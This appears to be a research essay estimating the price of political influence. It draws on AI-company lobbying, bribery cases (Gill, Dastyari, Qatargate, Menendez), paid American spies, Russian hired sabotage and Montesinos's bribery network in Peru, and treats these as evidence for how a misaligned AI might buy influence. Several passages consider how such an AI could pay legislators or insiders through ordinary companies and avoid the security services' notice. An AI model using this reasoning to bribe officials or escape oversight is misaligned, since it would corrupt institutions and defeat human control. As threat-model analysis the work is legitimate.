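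An AI seeking legal title to its own money would face a severe form of this problem. Several states have recently passed laws against AI personhood, so the AI would be asking for a conspicuous change that many legislators have already rejected.

### Lobbying by AI companies

OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Anthropic spent $3.1 million, more than four times its total the year before (Bloomberg Government, *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*). In the second quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million (Stan 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Older companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

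*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the Washington watchdog group POGO, puts combined third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. That is higher than Stan's figures suggest, perhaps because POGO also counts reports from outside lobbying firms.

Companies of all kinds spent $130 million lobbying on AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counts more than 3,500 lobbyists who worked on the subject at least once that year. Both figures are hard to interpret because a single lobbying report can cover several subjects without dividing the money between them. *Feeling the Elephant*, by the blogger cainhillier, cites a $60,000 payment by Microsoft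 that covered AI, cloud computing and other matters.

Nobody seems to have measured what this money achieves. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a search of news articles that found 27 ways AI companies try to influence regulation. Some of these could contribute to institutional capture, but the list doesn't show how often they work.

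The AI industry's most ambitious request, a federal override of state AI laws, has failed so far. It was one of the main subjects of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). Governors, state attorneys general and state legislators opposed a proposed ten-year ban on such laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a tax and spending bill. At least one AI company, Anthropic, also opposed the ban. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reports that a later attempt to attach similar language to a defence bill also failed. In June 2026 the companies were lobbying harder for a federal law, but its chances were shrinking, according to a news story quoted in *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* (2026), from Senator Warren's office.

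Congress has not passed strict federal rules for AI companies either, but this is weak evidence that their lobbyists are better at blocking laws than at passing them, because most bills fail. Only about 4 per cent of all bills became law in the Congress Kang studied. Members have introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, by a count that POGO cites, and at that rate about four of the 99 would pass.

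## Secret foreign payments to legislators

A company may lawfully pay a lobbyist to approach a legislator, but paying the legislator for a particular act is bribery. Prosecutors usually have to connect each payment to a favour, so their cases can reveal how much was paid for a single speech or phone call, which lobbying reports rarely do.

### Nathan Gill

Nathan Gill represented Wales in the European Parliament from 2014 to 2020, first for the UK Independence Party and later for the Brexit Party. He pleaded guilty to eight counts of bribery in September 2025. The Central Criminal Court's *R v Nathan Gill* (2025) lists what he agreed to do. His contact was Oleg Voloshyn, a pro-Russian Ukrainian politician. The judge found that the money and requests ultimately came from Viktor Medvedchuk, a Ukrainian party leader and close friend of Vladimir Putin.

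In December 2018 Gill read out a speech in the Parliament that Voloshyn had written for him about press freedom in Ukraine. Two months later Voloshyn promised him €5,000 for getting other members of the European Parliament (MEPs) to give interviews to 112 Ukraine, a television channel owned by an associate of Medvedchuk. Gill recruited four. In March he agreed to find more MEPs for at least another €5,000, and in May Voloshyn offered him €2,000 for an interview criticising Ukraine's new president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An MEP then earned about €105,000 a year before tax, so €2,000 was about a week's salary.

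The prosecution did not suggest that the other MEPs knew about the money. Gill had told Voloshyn that one of them, a German, would not need a reward. Voloshyn was therefore paying Gill partly to find people who would say these things without being paid.

Newsday (2025) reports that police estimate Gill took about £40,000 ($53,000) in all. In September 2021 they stopped him at Manchester Airport on his way to Moscow and found his messages to Voloshyn on his phone. The judge sentenced him to ten and a half years in prison, after taking a quarter off for his guilty plea.

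### Sam Dastyari and Huang Xiangmo

The best-known Australian payments were even smaller, and the recipient had declared them. In 2014 a company owned by Huang Xiangmo, a Chinese property developer living in Sydney, paid an A$5,000 legal bill for Sam Dastyari, a Labor senator. Dastyari later overspent his parliamentary travel budget, and a private college with Chinese links paid the A$1,670 he owed.

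In June 2016 Dastyari stood beside Huang and told Chinese-language reporters that the South China Sea was China's own affair and that Australia should stay out of it. The day before, Labor's defence spokesman had stated the party's position that the navy should be free to challenge China's claims there. Australian journalists later reported that Huang had withdrawn a promised A$400,000 donation to Labor because of the spokesman's remarks. Labor kept its policy. Nobody has proved that Dastyari spoke in return for having bills paid, and prosecutors never charged him.

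Huang and people linked to him also gave more than A$2 million to the two main parties. Australia's domestic intelligence agency warned both parties about him in 2015, but they continued to accept donations. In 2022 an anti-corruption commission in New South Wales found that Huang had supplied A$100,000 in cash given to Labor's Sydney headquarters in 2015 under the names of straw donors. State law barred property developers from donating. The commission's finding is not a criminal conviction.

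Dastyari gave up his front-bench post in September 2016, after the press noticed the travel bill. In November 2017, journalists published a recording of his South China Sea remarks and reported that he had warned Huang that the authorities were probably tapping his phone. Dastyari left the Senate after these reports. The government cancelled Huang's permanent residency while he was abroad.

In 2018 the Australian parliament made covert foreign interference a crime, required people who lobby for foreign governments to register, and banned most foreign political donations. The first person convicted under the interference law was Di Sanh Duong, a community leader in Melbourne. He had arranged a A$37,450 donation to a hospital and invited a federal minister to the handover. Prosecutors said he was cultivating the minister on China's behalf. They did not have to show that he had asked the minister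 for anything, and in 2023 a jury found him guilty of preparing for an act of foreign interference.

### Qatargate

On 9 December 2022 Belgian police raided homes across Brussels and began arresting people connected with the European Parliament. They found about €1.5 million in cash, according to *Three years on, former MEP Kaili still awaits trial* (Brezar, 2025). About €600,000 of it was at the home of Antonio Panzeri, an Italian former MEP, and €150,000 was at the home of Eva Kaili, a Greek MEP and one of the Parliament's 14 vice-presidents. Police also caught Kaili's father with several hundred thousand euros in a suitcase.

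The prosecutors allege that Qatar, Morocco and Mauritania bribed MEPs and their staff. They say Qatar wanted to stop resolutions criticising its human rights record and to get visa-free travel to the EU for its citizens. Morocco allegedly wanted, among other things, friendlier treatment of its claim to Western Sahara. Qatar and Morocco deny the allegations.

Panzeri made a deal with prosecutors in January 2023 for a lighter sentence, promising to name the people he had bribed. Kaili's partner, Francesco Giorgi, who had worked for Panzeri, admitted taking bribes but said that Kaili was not directly involved. Kaili is charged with corruption, money laundering and taking part in a criminal organisation, all of which she denies. Much of the case depends on Panzeri, and Giorgi secretly recorded an investigator saying that Panzeri was lying.

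The €1.5 million is the cash police happened to find, not the price of anything in particular. Other money may already have been spent, and some of the cash may never have been meant for a sitting MEP.

The alleged bribes had little visible effect on the texts that the Parliament adopted. In November 2022 Kaili praised Qatar's labour reforms in a debate, but three days later the Parliament passed a resolution deploring the deaths of migrant workers there. Qatar's supporters may have softened some of the resolution's wording. On 1 December a committee backed visa-free travel for Qataris, and Kaili voted for it although she was not normally a member. After the arrests the Parliament suspended all legislative work on Qatar. In January 2023 it also criticised Morocco's treatment of journalists, in its first such resolution on Morocco for more than 25 years.

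Four years after the raids, there has been no trial. The first investigating judge, Michel Claise, withdrew in June 2023 because his son was in business with the son of another MEP, Marie Arena. Prosecutors later charged Arena with taking part in a criminal organisation. Defence lawyers also challenged the role of Belgian intelligence and the search of Kaili's home. LaPresse (2026) reports that the Brussels Court of Appeal rejected most of these objections in February 2026 and let the investigation continue.

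The investigation has since widened. In December 2025 the European Parliament voted 497 to 139 to lift the immunity of the Italian MEP Alessandra Moretti, according to its *Demande de levée de l'immunité d'Alessandra Moretti* (2025). On the same day it refused, by 382 to 254, to lift the immunity of her colleague Elisabetta Gualmini, according to its *Demande de levée de l'immunité d'Elisabetta Gualmini* (2025). Belgium issued an arrest warrant for the former EU commissioner Dimitris Avramopoulos in June 2026, according to Euronews' *Qatargate* (2026). Euronews' *Greek parliament lifts Avramopoulos immunity for Brussels corruption probe* (2026) reports that he denies wrongdoing and had himself asked for the proceedings to go ahead.

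The Italian case has helped the defence. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that prosecutors in Milan had found no evidence that a consultancy linked to Panzeri had brought bribes into Italy, and planned to ask for the case to be closed. According to the Greek news site Newpost, Kaili said in October 2026 that an Italian court had shelved the case after looking at the same evidence as the Belgians, and she called the affair a judicial scandal. But the Italian case was about laundering money through one company, so closing it doesn't settle whether anyone paid MEPs in Brussels.

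### Robert Menendez

Robert Menendez, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, had much more power over foreign policy than any of these legislators. He was his party's most senior member on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which he chaired from 2021. In July 2024 a jury convicted him on 16 counts. The IRS's *Statement of U.S. Attorney Damian Williams on the convictions* (2024) lists separate bribery counts involving Egypt and Qatar, and one count of acting as a foreign agent while in public office.

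Senator Robert Menendez's bribes came from three New Jersey businessmen, not directly from a foreign government. The IRS's *Former U.S. Senator Robert Menendez sentenced to 11 years in prison* (2025), a summary by the prosecutors, describes the payments. In June 2022 FBI agents found more than $480,000 in cash and gold bars worth over $100,000 at the house he shared with his wife, Nadine. A company run by her friend Wael Hana, an Egyptian-American, had paid $23,000 towards her mortgage and $30,000 for a job with little or no work. Jose Uribe, who worked in insurance and trucking, bought her a Mercedes convertible worth more than $60,000. Menendez said that some of the cash was his own savings. The judge ordered him to forfeit over $900,000, according to JURIST's *Former US Senator Bob Menendez sentenced to 11 years in prison*.

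Menendez helped Egypt by sharing the number and nationalities of people working at the US embassy in Cairo, and by secretly writing a letter urging other senators to release $300 million in aid. He also told his wife to tell her Egyptian contacts that he would approve a $99 million sale of tank ammunition, according to Fortune (2024).

Egypt may have spent almost nothing on the payments to the Menendezes. In 2019 it gave Hana's company, which had no experience in the field, the sole right to certify that American food exports to Egypt met Islamic dietary rules. The company used its new income to make them. American meat suppliers bore at least part of the cost through higher charges.

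Several of the favours needed other people's cooperation, and they refused. Menendez told a senior official at the Department of Agriculture to stop opposing the monopoly, but the official would not. Hana's company kept the monopoly anyway, because the decision was Egypt's. Menendez also contacted New Jersey's attorney general about a fraud case involving an associate of Uribe. The attorney general thought this was improper and didn't tell his staff about it.

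The third businessman, the property developer Fred Daibes, was facing federal charges. Menendez recommended a new chief federal prosecutor for New Jersey whom he hoped to influence, and asked a political adviser to contact the prosecutor about Daibes. The adviser never did, and the prosecutor's office handled the case as before. Daibes also wanted investment from a fund with ties to Qatar's government, so Menendez publicly praised Qatar and sent Daibes the text to pass on. The jury found that Daibes had bribed Menendez to help Qatar, but it did not find that Qatar had paid a bribe.

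Menendez is serving an 11-year sentence. According to the IRS's *Nadine Menendez sentenced to 54 months in prison*, Hana received just over eight years, Daibes seven, and Nadine Menendez, who was tried separately, four and a half. Uribe pleaded guilty and testified against the others.

All four are appealing against their convictions. Their lawyers told a federal appeals court in September 2026 that the Constitution's speech or debate clause protected what Menendez had done (Warren, 2026, *Ex-NJ Sen. Bob Menendez trying to get his 'gold bars' corruption conviction*). The clause shields members of Congress from prosecution over their legislative work. The three judges seemed open to this argument. One was more sceptical of a second argument, that Menendez's meeting with the attorney general was not an "official act" of the kind bribery law requires.

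### Why the prices look low

| Case and legal position | Payment | Length | Favour | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gill: pleaded guilty | About £40,000, by police estimate | Charges cover December 2018 to July 2019 | Scripted speeches and interviews, recruiting other MEPs | Police searched his phone in 2021 |
| Dastyari: never charged | A$6,670 in bills | 2014 to 2016 | Remarks on the South China Sea, with no proven link to the bills | Public declarations, then a leaked recording |
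| Qatargate: no trial yet, though two suspects have made admissions | €1.5 million in cash seized | Several years, by the prosecution's account | Alleged help with resolutions and visas | Intelligence inquiry, then raids in December 2022 |
| Menendez: convicted, appealing | Over $900,000 forfeited | 2018 to 2022 | Help for Egypt, Qatar and three businessmen | FBI search in June 2022 |

Gill's £40,000 comes to about £5,000 ($6,600) for each of his eight counts. If we count seven separate favours by Menendez, the $900,000 he forfeited comes to almost $130,000 per favour, about 20 times as much. The comparison is rough, since nobody agreed a price for each of Menendez's favours. But a difference of this kind makes sense, because Menendez was one of 100 senators and led his party on an important committee, while Gill was one of 751 MEPs and his party had little influence in the Parliament.

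Gill also gave up very little in return for the money. Any MEP may criticise Ukraine's government, and many do so unpaid. Only the payment was illegal, so he could expect to avoid punishment as long as it stayed secret, whereas an officer who joins a failed coup can't hide what he has done.

We can estimate how safe Gill must have felt. If *q* is the chance of conviction and *L* is what a conviction would cost the legislator, the least they should accept is about

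*s* = *qL*,

ignoring the effort involved and any moral reluctance. Suppose Gill would have paid £1 million to avoid prison and disgrace. Then £40,000 was enough only if he put his chance of conviction below 4 per cent. If he had put it at 30 per cent, he should have asked for £300,000. The low price may therefore tell us more about his confidence than about the value of an MEP's help.

The recorded payment can also be much less than the buyer spent. Medvedchuk may have given Voloshyn more than Voloshyn passed on to Gill, and the monopoly Egypt gave Hana was probably worth far more to him than he paid the Menendezes.

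The sample is also unusual in how the cases came to light. Belgian intelligence was already looking into foreign influence when the Qatargate investigation began. Australia's intelligence agency had been watching Huang, and the FBI had intercepted Voloshyn in Washington two months before police stopped Gill. Security services are particularly alert to people close to the Russian and Chinese governments. They might be slower to notice a misaligned AI paying legislators through an ordinary company with no foreign connections. If so, the known cases would overstate the AI's risk of being caught.

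American cases are also unrepresentative because the Constitution's speech or debate clause limits what prosecutors can show a jury. They can prosecute a member of Congress for promising a vote in return for money, but they can't use the vote itself as evidence. Bribes for phone calls and letters to officials are easier to prove, so they may reach court more often than bribes for votes, even if buyers care more about votes.

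### Whether the money changed a binding decision

None of the four cases clearly shows a payment changing policy. Gill made speeches, gave interviews and submitted a written question to the European Commission, none of which bound anyone. Dastyari's remarks did not change Labor's policy, and the scandal helped produce laws that made it harder to buy influence for China in Australia.

The Parliament's resolutions on human rights are not binding either. Visa-free travel would have been binding, but it needed the approval of the full Parliament and of EU governments. Kaili cast one vote in a committee that supported it by a clear majority. Even if the prosecutors are right about the bribes, Qatar lost a measure that had been making progress without bribery.

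Menendez came closest, because he could hold up an arms sale by himself. By custom, the State Department formally notifies Congress of a large sale only after the chair and the senior opposition member of each chamber's foreign affairs committee approve it. The department can go ahead over their objections but seldom does. Menendez told the Egyptians that he would approve the ammunition sale, but nobody has shown that he would have blocked it without the bribes.

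As in lobbying, blocking is easier than getting something approved, so his position would have been worth more to someone who wanted to stop a sale. If each of the four approves a typical sale 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four approve it 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). A bribe that makes one of them certain to approve raises this to 73 per cent (0.9³), while one that makes him certain to object lowers it to zero, unless the State Department overrides the objection.

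## Payments to spies inside United States intelligence

Several of the favours Menendez sold had no effect because other officials refused to cooperate. Spies rarely have this problem, since anyone with access to a secret can copy it without a colleague's agreement. If money can reliably buy anything from an insider, it should be able to buy secrets.

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947 – 2015* (Herbig, 2017), written for the US defence department, covers 209 Americans. Most had been convicted of spying or a related offence, and the others included people who defected or died before trial.

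### Who received money

Herbig found payment records for 172 of them, grouped here by when they started spying.

| Total received | 1947–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 | 41 | 34 | 94 |
| Under $1,000 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| $1,000 to $9,999 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 |
| $10,000 to $99,999 | 15 | 8 | 9 | 32 |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| $1 million or more | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

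More than half of the spies, 94 people, received nothing. The authorities caught 46 of them before they could hand anything over, and another 24 acted out of loyalty to a cause or another country and didn't ask for money. Excluding the 46, about 62 per cent of the spies received something. The median paid spy earned between $10,000 and $100,000 over a whole career.

The share who earned nothing rose from 35 per cent in the first period to 68 per cent in the last, but the decline in foreign payments is probably smaller than this suggests. Large totals take years to earn, and the spies who earn them can go uncaught for decades. Alexander Ma, a former CIA officer, took $50,000 from Chinese intelligence in 2001, but the FBI did not arrest him until 2020. Anyone like him who was still undiscovered in 2015 is missing from the last column. That column also includes more people who leaked secrets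 to the press or broke export laws, and leakers are not usually paid.

It is hard to say whether paid spies are over-represented among those caught. Unexplained wealth attracts attention, but the FBI also catches many beginners by posing as a buyer before any real buyer has paid them.

Foreign intelligence services recruited only 57, or just over a quarter, of the 207 people whose route into spying Herbig could establish. Of the rest, 120 volunteered and friends or relatives brought in 30.

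### Why money is seldom the only motive

Money was a motive for 136 of the 209 spies and the only motive for 53 of them. Among those who started after 1990, 37 wanted money, and seven of those had no other motive. These numbers are rough because Herbig's researchers judged motives from published accounts, often relying on what spies said after their arrest.

Money was the main motive for 63 per cent of those who started in the 1980s and 37 per cent of those who started later. The share motivated by "divided loyalties", Herbig's term for putting another country or a cause before the United States, rose from 18 per cent to just over a third. By then more people with foreign ties had sensitive jobs, and the later group covers a wider range of offences. The Soviet Union, which had been the main buyer of American secrets, had also collapsed. China became the most common destination for secrets,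 followed by Russia and Cuba.

Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for Chinese intelligence, bought information from two Pentagon officials whose motives were mixed. James Fondren, a retired air force officer, was trying to start a consulting business, and Kuo was his only client. Between 1997 and 2008 he wrote 30 papers for Kuo at $800 to $1,500 each, or at most $45,000 in total. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst, took cash and gambling trips, but he also hoped to become a partner in a defence consultancy that Kuo claimed to be setting up, and he thought his information was going to Taiwan. Bergersen received nearly five years in prison and Fondren three.

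Even people who spy for money may want it as proof that they aren't failures. Aldrich Ames, the best-paid spy described here, told an interviewer that the money meant "Rick Ames was not a failure". Herbig cites a psychiatrist who interviewed three other spies and thought that the wish for money usually came from an intolerable feeling of failure. Three interviews can't establish that, but if it's true, it would help explain why so few of the many officials with debts ever sell a secret.

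### Ames, Hanssen and Walker

| Spy and employer | Years active | Known payment | Average per active year |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Walker, US Navy | 1967–85 | About $1 million | $57,000 |
| Robert Hanssen, FBI | 1979–81, 1985–91, 1999–2001 | At least $571,000 and three diamonds | $60,000 |
| Aldrich Ames, CIA | 1985–94 | About $2.5 million | $280,000 |
| Ana Montes, Defense Intelligence Agency | 1985–2001 | Some expenses | Almost nothing |

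Ames based his first price on his debts. He owed about $46,000 under the separation agreement with his first wife, and in April 1985 he asked the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, for $50,000. In return, he named two or three Soviets who had approached the CIA and who he believed were really working for the KGB, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). He considered the information almost worthless, but the KGB paid him the full $50,000.

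On 13 June Ames gave the KGB documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources on the Soviet Union. Nobody had asked him for them or promised him any more money. He later said he had feared that these sources might expose him, and had been sure he could have as much money as he wanted. The KGB did not promise him another $2 million until towards the end of the year. The CIA lost virtually all its Soviet agents, and the Soviet Union executed ten of them. The June documents had no separate price, because the first $50,000 had already given Ames a reason to hand them over.

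The later payments kept Ames working, but they also helped investigators find him. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house and bought two Jaguars on a salary of less than $70,000. A colleague reported his wealth in November 1989. The inquiry stalled when its only investigator went on a two-month training course, and bank records did not reveal until 1992 that his deposits matched his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. He received a life sentence and died in prison in January 2026, according to AP's *CIA turncoat Aldrich Ames, who sold U.S. secrets to the Soviets* (2026).

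Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked against Soviet spies, volunteered to spy for Moscow three times. The Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) puts his earnings at at least $21,000 from Soviet military intelligence, then at least $500,000 and diamonds from the KGB, and finally $50,000 from its Russian successor. It attributes his spying to low self-esteem, a lifelong fascination with espionage, money and a belief that he wouldn't be caught.

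Hanssen's second period contributed to at least three executions and did hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of damage to American intelligence programmes. If the damage was $200 million, it was 400 times what the KGB paid him in cash. But that figure measures America's loss, which is not the same as the Soviet Union's gain. Some of what the KGB paid Hanssen for was confirmation of what it already knew. In October 1985 he named two KGB officers who were secretly helping the FBI, both of whom Ames had named in June.

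It also had little control over Hanssen. He hid his identity from his handlers, so they could not easily put pressure on him when he stopped. He broke off contact in 1981 after his wife caught him reading a message from them, and again in December 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing and a new mole hunt was starting. The FBI identified him from a file it bought from a former Russian intelligence officer, reportedly for $7 million, more than ten times what Hanssen was paid for spying.

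John Walker, a navy communications specialist with a failing bar, needed cash when he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in October 1967. The KGB paid him about $1 million over almost 20 years, according to FBI Studies (2015). In return, it got the settings for American code machines. The FBI's *The Year of the Spy* says he compromised at least a million classified messages, so the Soviet Union paid at most about a dollar per message.

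The Soviet Union needed more than the settings it paid for to read the messages, because they were of little use without the machines. In January 1968, North Korea captured an American spy ship with one of the machines on board. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) describes how the North Koreans quickly flew cargo to Moscow that probably came from the ship. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* compares the result with Britain's reading of German naval codes in the Second World War. Much of the value of such access would have come in a war at sea, which never happened.

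Walker later recruited his son, his brother and a friend, Jerry Whitworth. Whitworth deliberately ruined a set of photographs, hoping the KGB would pay for them twice. Walker's wife had known about the spying since about 1968, but she did not tell the FBI until November 1984, after their divorce. The agent who interviewed her thought she had been drinking and recommended no action. A supervisor revived the case after a routine check of old files.

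All three men sold secrets for much less than the damage they did, probably because they thought they were safe. Ames risked life in prison, so taking $50,000, like Gill's taking £40,000, makes sense only if he thought he was very unlikely to be convicted. Ames told investigators that he might never have started if he had known he would have to take a lie-detector test the following year, though he passed it. The inspector general found that the FBI had essentially nothing in place to deter a spy in those years.

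### Spies who worked without pay

Ana Montes was the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba, and for 16 years she told the Cuban government much of what she learned. She objected to American policy in Latin America and took no payment beyond some expenses. She revealed the identities of four American undercover officers. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, and she served more than 20 years in prison.

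Gwendolyn and Walter Kendall Myers spied for Cuba for three decades without pay, according to Herbig. Between 1979 and 1985, Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army weapons centre, took home about 150 secret documents for an Israeli official to photograph, apparently also without pay. The FBI arrested him in 2008, when he was in his eighties, and a judge fined him $50,000. In April 2024 a judge sentenced Manuel Rocha, a former American ambassador, to 15 years for secretly working for Cuba since the 1970s. An undercover agent had recorded him praising Fidel Castro and calling the United States "the enemy".

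Cuba therefore got some of its best sources for almost nothing, and those sources had no luxury purchases to explain. But a spy who acts from conviction may lose faith or refuse to help with something that offends them. Still, a buyer with only money to offer, as an AI might be, would have to rely on people more like Ames, whose pay leaves bank records.

### American cases since 2024

| Seller | What they sold | Payment | Sentence |
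|---|---|---|---|
| Wenheng Zhao, US Navy | Plans for a Pacific exercise and details of a radar system | $14,866 | 27 months, January 2024 |
| Korbein Schultz, US Army | At least 92 sensitive documents | About $42,000 | Seven years, April 2025 |
| Michael Schena, State Department | Classified documents | $10,000 | Four years, September 2025 |
| Jinchao Wei, US Navy | Manuals for his ship and other vessels | More than $12,000 | 16 years and eight months, January 2026 |

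In each case, prosecutors linked the buyer to China. The sums fall in the same range as the median in Herbig's data, but inflation has made them worth much less. Wei's $12,000 was worth a little over $3,000 in 1980 prices. He earned it over about 18 months, and it probably added around a quarter to a junior sailor's basic pay. Schultz received $200 for an early document about what the army had learned from the war in Ukraine, and about $450 per document on average.

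None of the four had anything like Ames's access. Ship manuals are useful to a rival navy, but nobody has shown that these particular sales changed what China could do. The prison terms also didn't rise with the payments. Wei was paid less than Zhao but got a prison term more than seven times as long. Zhao pleaded guilty to conspiracy and bribery, while a jury convicted Wei of espionage.

The buyers approached Wei and Schultz, whereas Walker, Ames and Hanssen had offered themselves to a foreign government. Recruitment started by the buyer may have become more common since Herbig's data ended, though a handful of prosecutions is too few to tell. Approaching junior staff is cheap for the buyer, who can make many offers and needs only a few people to accept.

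### Paid sabotage in Europe

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. Russia began relying more on locals hired online for a single job, often by someone they never met. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, counted three suspected Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. Not all involved people hired this way, and Russia denies responsibility.

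Many of the recruits were young or already involved in crime, and few had access to anything secret. In December 2023 a Polish court convicted 14 people from Ukraine, Belarus and Russia of working for a network that had watched railway lines carrying aid to Ukraine and prepared to derail a train. In May 2024 a Ukrainian teenager, Daniil Bardadim, set fire to an Ikea shop in Vilnius, hoping to receive €10,000 and a used BMW. A Lithuanian court sentenced him to three years and four months in prison.

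Two months earlier, a group organised by Dylan Earl, a British drug dealer, had burned a warehouse in east London that held aid for Ukraine. The fire did about £1 million of damage. Earl's contact in Wagner, a Russian mercenary organisation, complained that the group had acted without his approval and said it would be impossible to pay for the fire. In October 2025, a judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison and gave five other men shorter terms.

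The Russians got the fire cheaply, but they couldn't choose when it happened, and the men who set it couldn't make them pay. Neither side could go to court. A buyer who cheats recruits saves money once, but may then find it harder to hire others or leave behind resentful people with information for the police.

Nobody can calculate an arrest rate from such cases, because court records leave out people who took an advance and did nothing, as well as those who got away. In November 2025 an explosion damaged the railway between Warsaw and Lublin. The Polish government identified the suspects as two Ukrainians working for Russia, but they had already crossed into Belarus. The capture of a recruit may hardly matter to a sponsor abroad, since the recruit often knows only a screen name.

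In both the warehouse fire and Ames's sale of documents, a few people could do everything the buyer needed in one day, without authority over anyone else. Lasting influence over a government's decisions is harder to buy, because the insider has to keep a senior job and use it as the buyer wants for years. Montes came closest to providing that influence, and Cuba didn't pay her for it either. She helped write official American assessments of Cuba, including a 1998 report that played down the country's military threat, though many analysts who weren't spies agreed with the report's conclusion.

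## Bribing a whole set of institutions: Peru under Montesinos

In the late 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service, bought lasting influence by paying legislators, judges and broadcasters, many of them every month. He made people sign receipts and contracts, and he filmed many of them taking the cash. McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* to compare what he paid in each institution.

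Montesinos had lost his army post over charges of selling secrets to the United States, then worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. Alberto Fujimori, a newcomer to politics with no real party, won the presidency in 1990 and put Montesinos in charge of intelligence. Fujimori closed Congress in 1992, but Peru held elections again in 1995 and still had courts, opposition parties and private television. By 1998 Montesinos's main aim was to win Fujimori a third term. McMillan told Felch and Montgomery, in *Vladimiro Montesinos and the Art of the Bribe*, that Montesinos paid bribes to control the country, although people normally think of bribes as a way to get rich.

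### The price list

| Recipients | Usual payment per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition members of Congress | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million |

A member of Congress officially earned about $4,500 a month, plus the same amount for expenses. Montesinos and the members haggled over the bribes. He offered one member $5,000 a month, but the man said he would spend that in a week and got $20,000. The best-paid member received $50,000 after three weeks of talks, during which her husband, a mayor, advised her.

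Channel 4, which had the largest audience, signed a contract for $1.5 million a month from November 1999 to April 2000. Channel 2 received $500,000 a month and let Montesinos approve its headlines every day. McMillan and Zoido give two figures for Channel 5, about $500,000 a month and a $9 million contract. Their monthly total of over $3 million for the channels fits the larger figure better. Newspapers were much cheaper. The tabloid *El Tío* charged $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $500 for a short article.

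Some of these totals are uncertain. Receipts cover only about $100,000 of the payments to judges, and the rest is a guess about 26 judges whose payments are unknown. The figure for Congress apparently leaves out one-off payments and the $103,000 a month that went to six members of Fujimori's own party. Montesinos's bookkeeper said one defector received $490,000 in three instalments.

The totals also come from different months, since the television contracts ran up to the April 2000 election and most of the legislators signed just after it. Paying everyone at these rates for a year would have cost Montesinos about $43 million, or nearly $80 million in 2024 prices. The $43 million would have been less than 0.1 per cent of Peru's national output at the time.

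### Why a majority in Congress was cheap

In 2000, Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Peru's Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos bribed 17 of the 69 opposition members. He paid 12 to change parties, which gave the government 63 seats, and five to stay in their own parties and inform on them.

If Montesinos had bought exactly 10 opposition members, any one of them could have ended the majority by leaving. Each would have had hold-up power, the bargaining strength of someone who can wreck a scheme alone, and could have demanded a large share of what the majority was worth. With 12, the government still had 62 votes if one left, and dozens of other opposition members could have replaced that person. So nobody could ask for much more than the least a replacement would accept.

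McMillan and Zoido cite *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) for the idea of buying spare votes, but the buyer in that paper does so for a different reason. A rival gets a last chance to buy the votes back. Suppose a committee of five needs three votes to pass a proposal, its members don't care about the outcome, and the rival will spend up to $12,000.

- If the first buyer pays three members, the rival has to win back only one. Each must therefore already have $12,000, for a total of $36,000.
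- If the buyer pays four, the rival has to win back two. $6,000 each is enough, for a total of $24,000.
- If the buyer pays all five, the rival has to win back three. $4,000 each is enough, for a total of $20,000.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of what competition would have cost Montesinos. Let *s* be the least a member would accept for joining the government, *W* the rival's monthly budget and *k* the number of members he buys. The rival has to win back *k* − 9 of them to break the majority, so the monthly cost is

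*k* × (*s* + *W* / (*k* − 9)),

assuming that the rival can't bribe the 51 loyal members. If *s* and *W* are both $15,000, ten members cost $300,000 and 12 cost $240,000, which is the cheapest option. If the rival has $1 million, the cheapest option is to buy 33 or 34 members for nearly $1.9 million. Congress was cheap partly because nobody was bidding against Montesinos.

In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, Fehrler and Schneider (2019) had volunteers play the two buyers, while the legislators' votes followed fixed rules. The volunteers bought more votes than they needed, as the theory predicts, but the number and size of their bribes often differed from its exact predictions.

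### Whether votes could have been cheaper still

In theory, Montesinos might have paid almost nothing by making the kind of offer described earlier, with a large sum due only for a decisive vote. In Dal Bó's example, three neighbours own a green space that a developer wants to buy at a very low price. Suppose the sale needs two votes and would cost each neighbour $100,000. The developer promises each of them a penny for a "yes" vote, and another $100,000 if that vote is decisive. All three vote "yes", so no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays three pennies.

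The trick is fragile, and small changes to the rules make it much more expensive.

| Change to the example | Least the developer must pay |
|---|---|
| None | Almost nothing |
| The developer can see the result but not how anyone voted | $200,000 |
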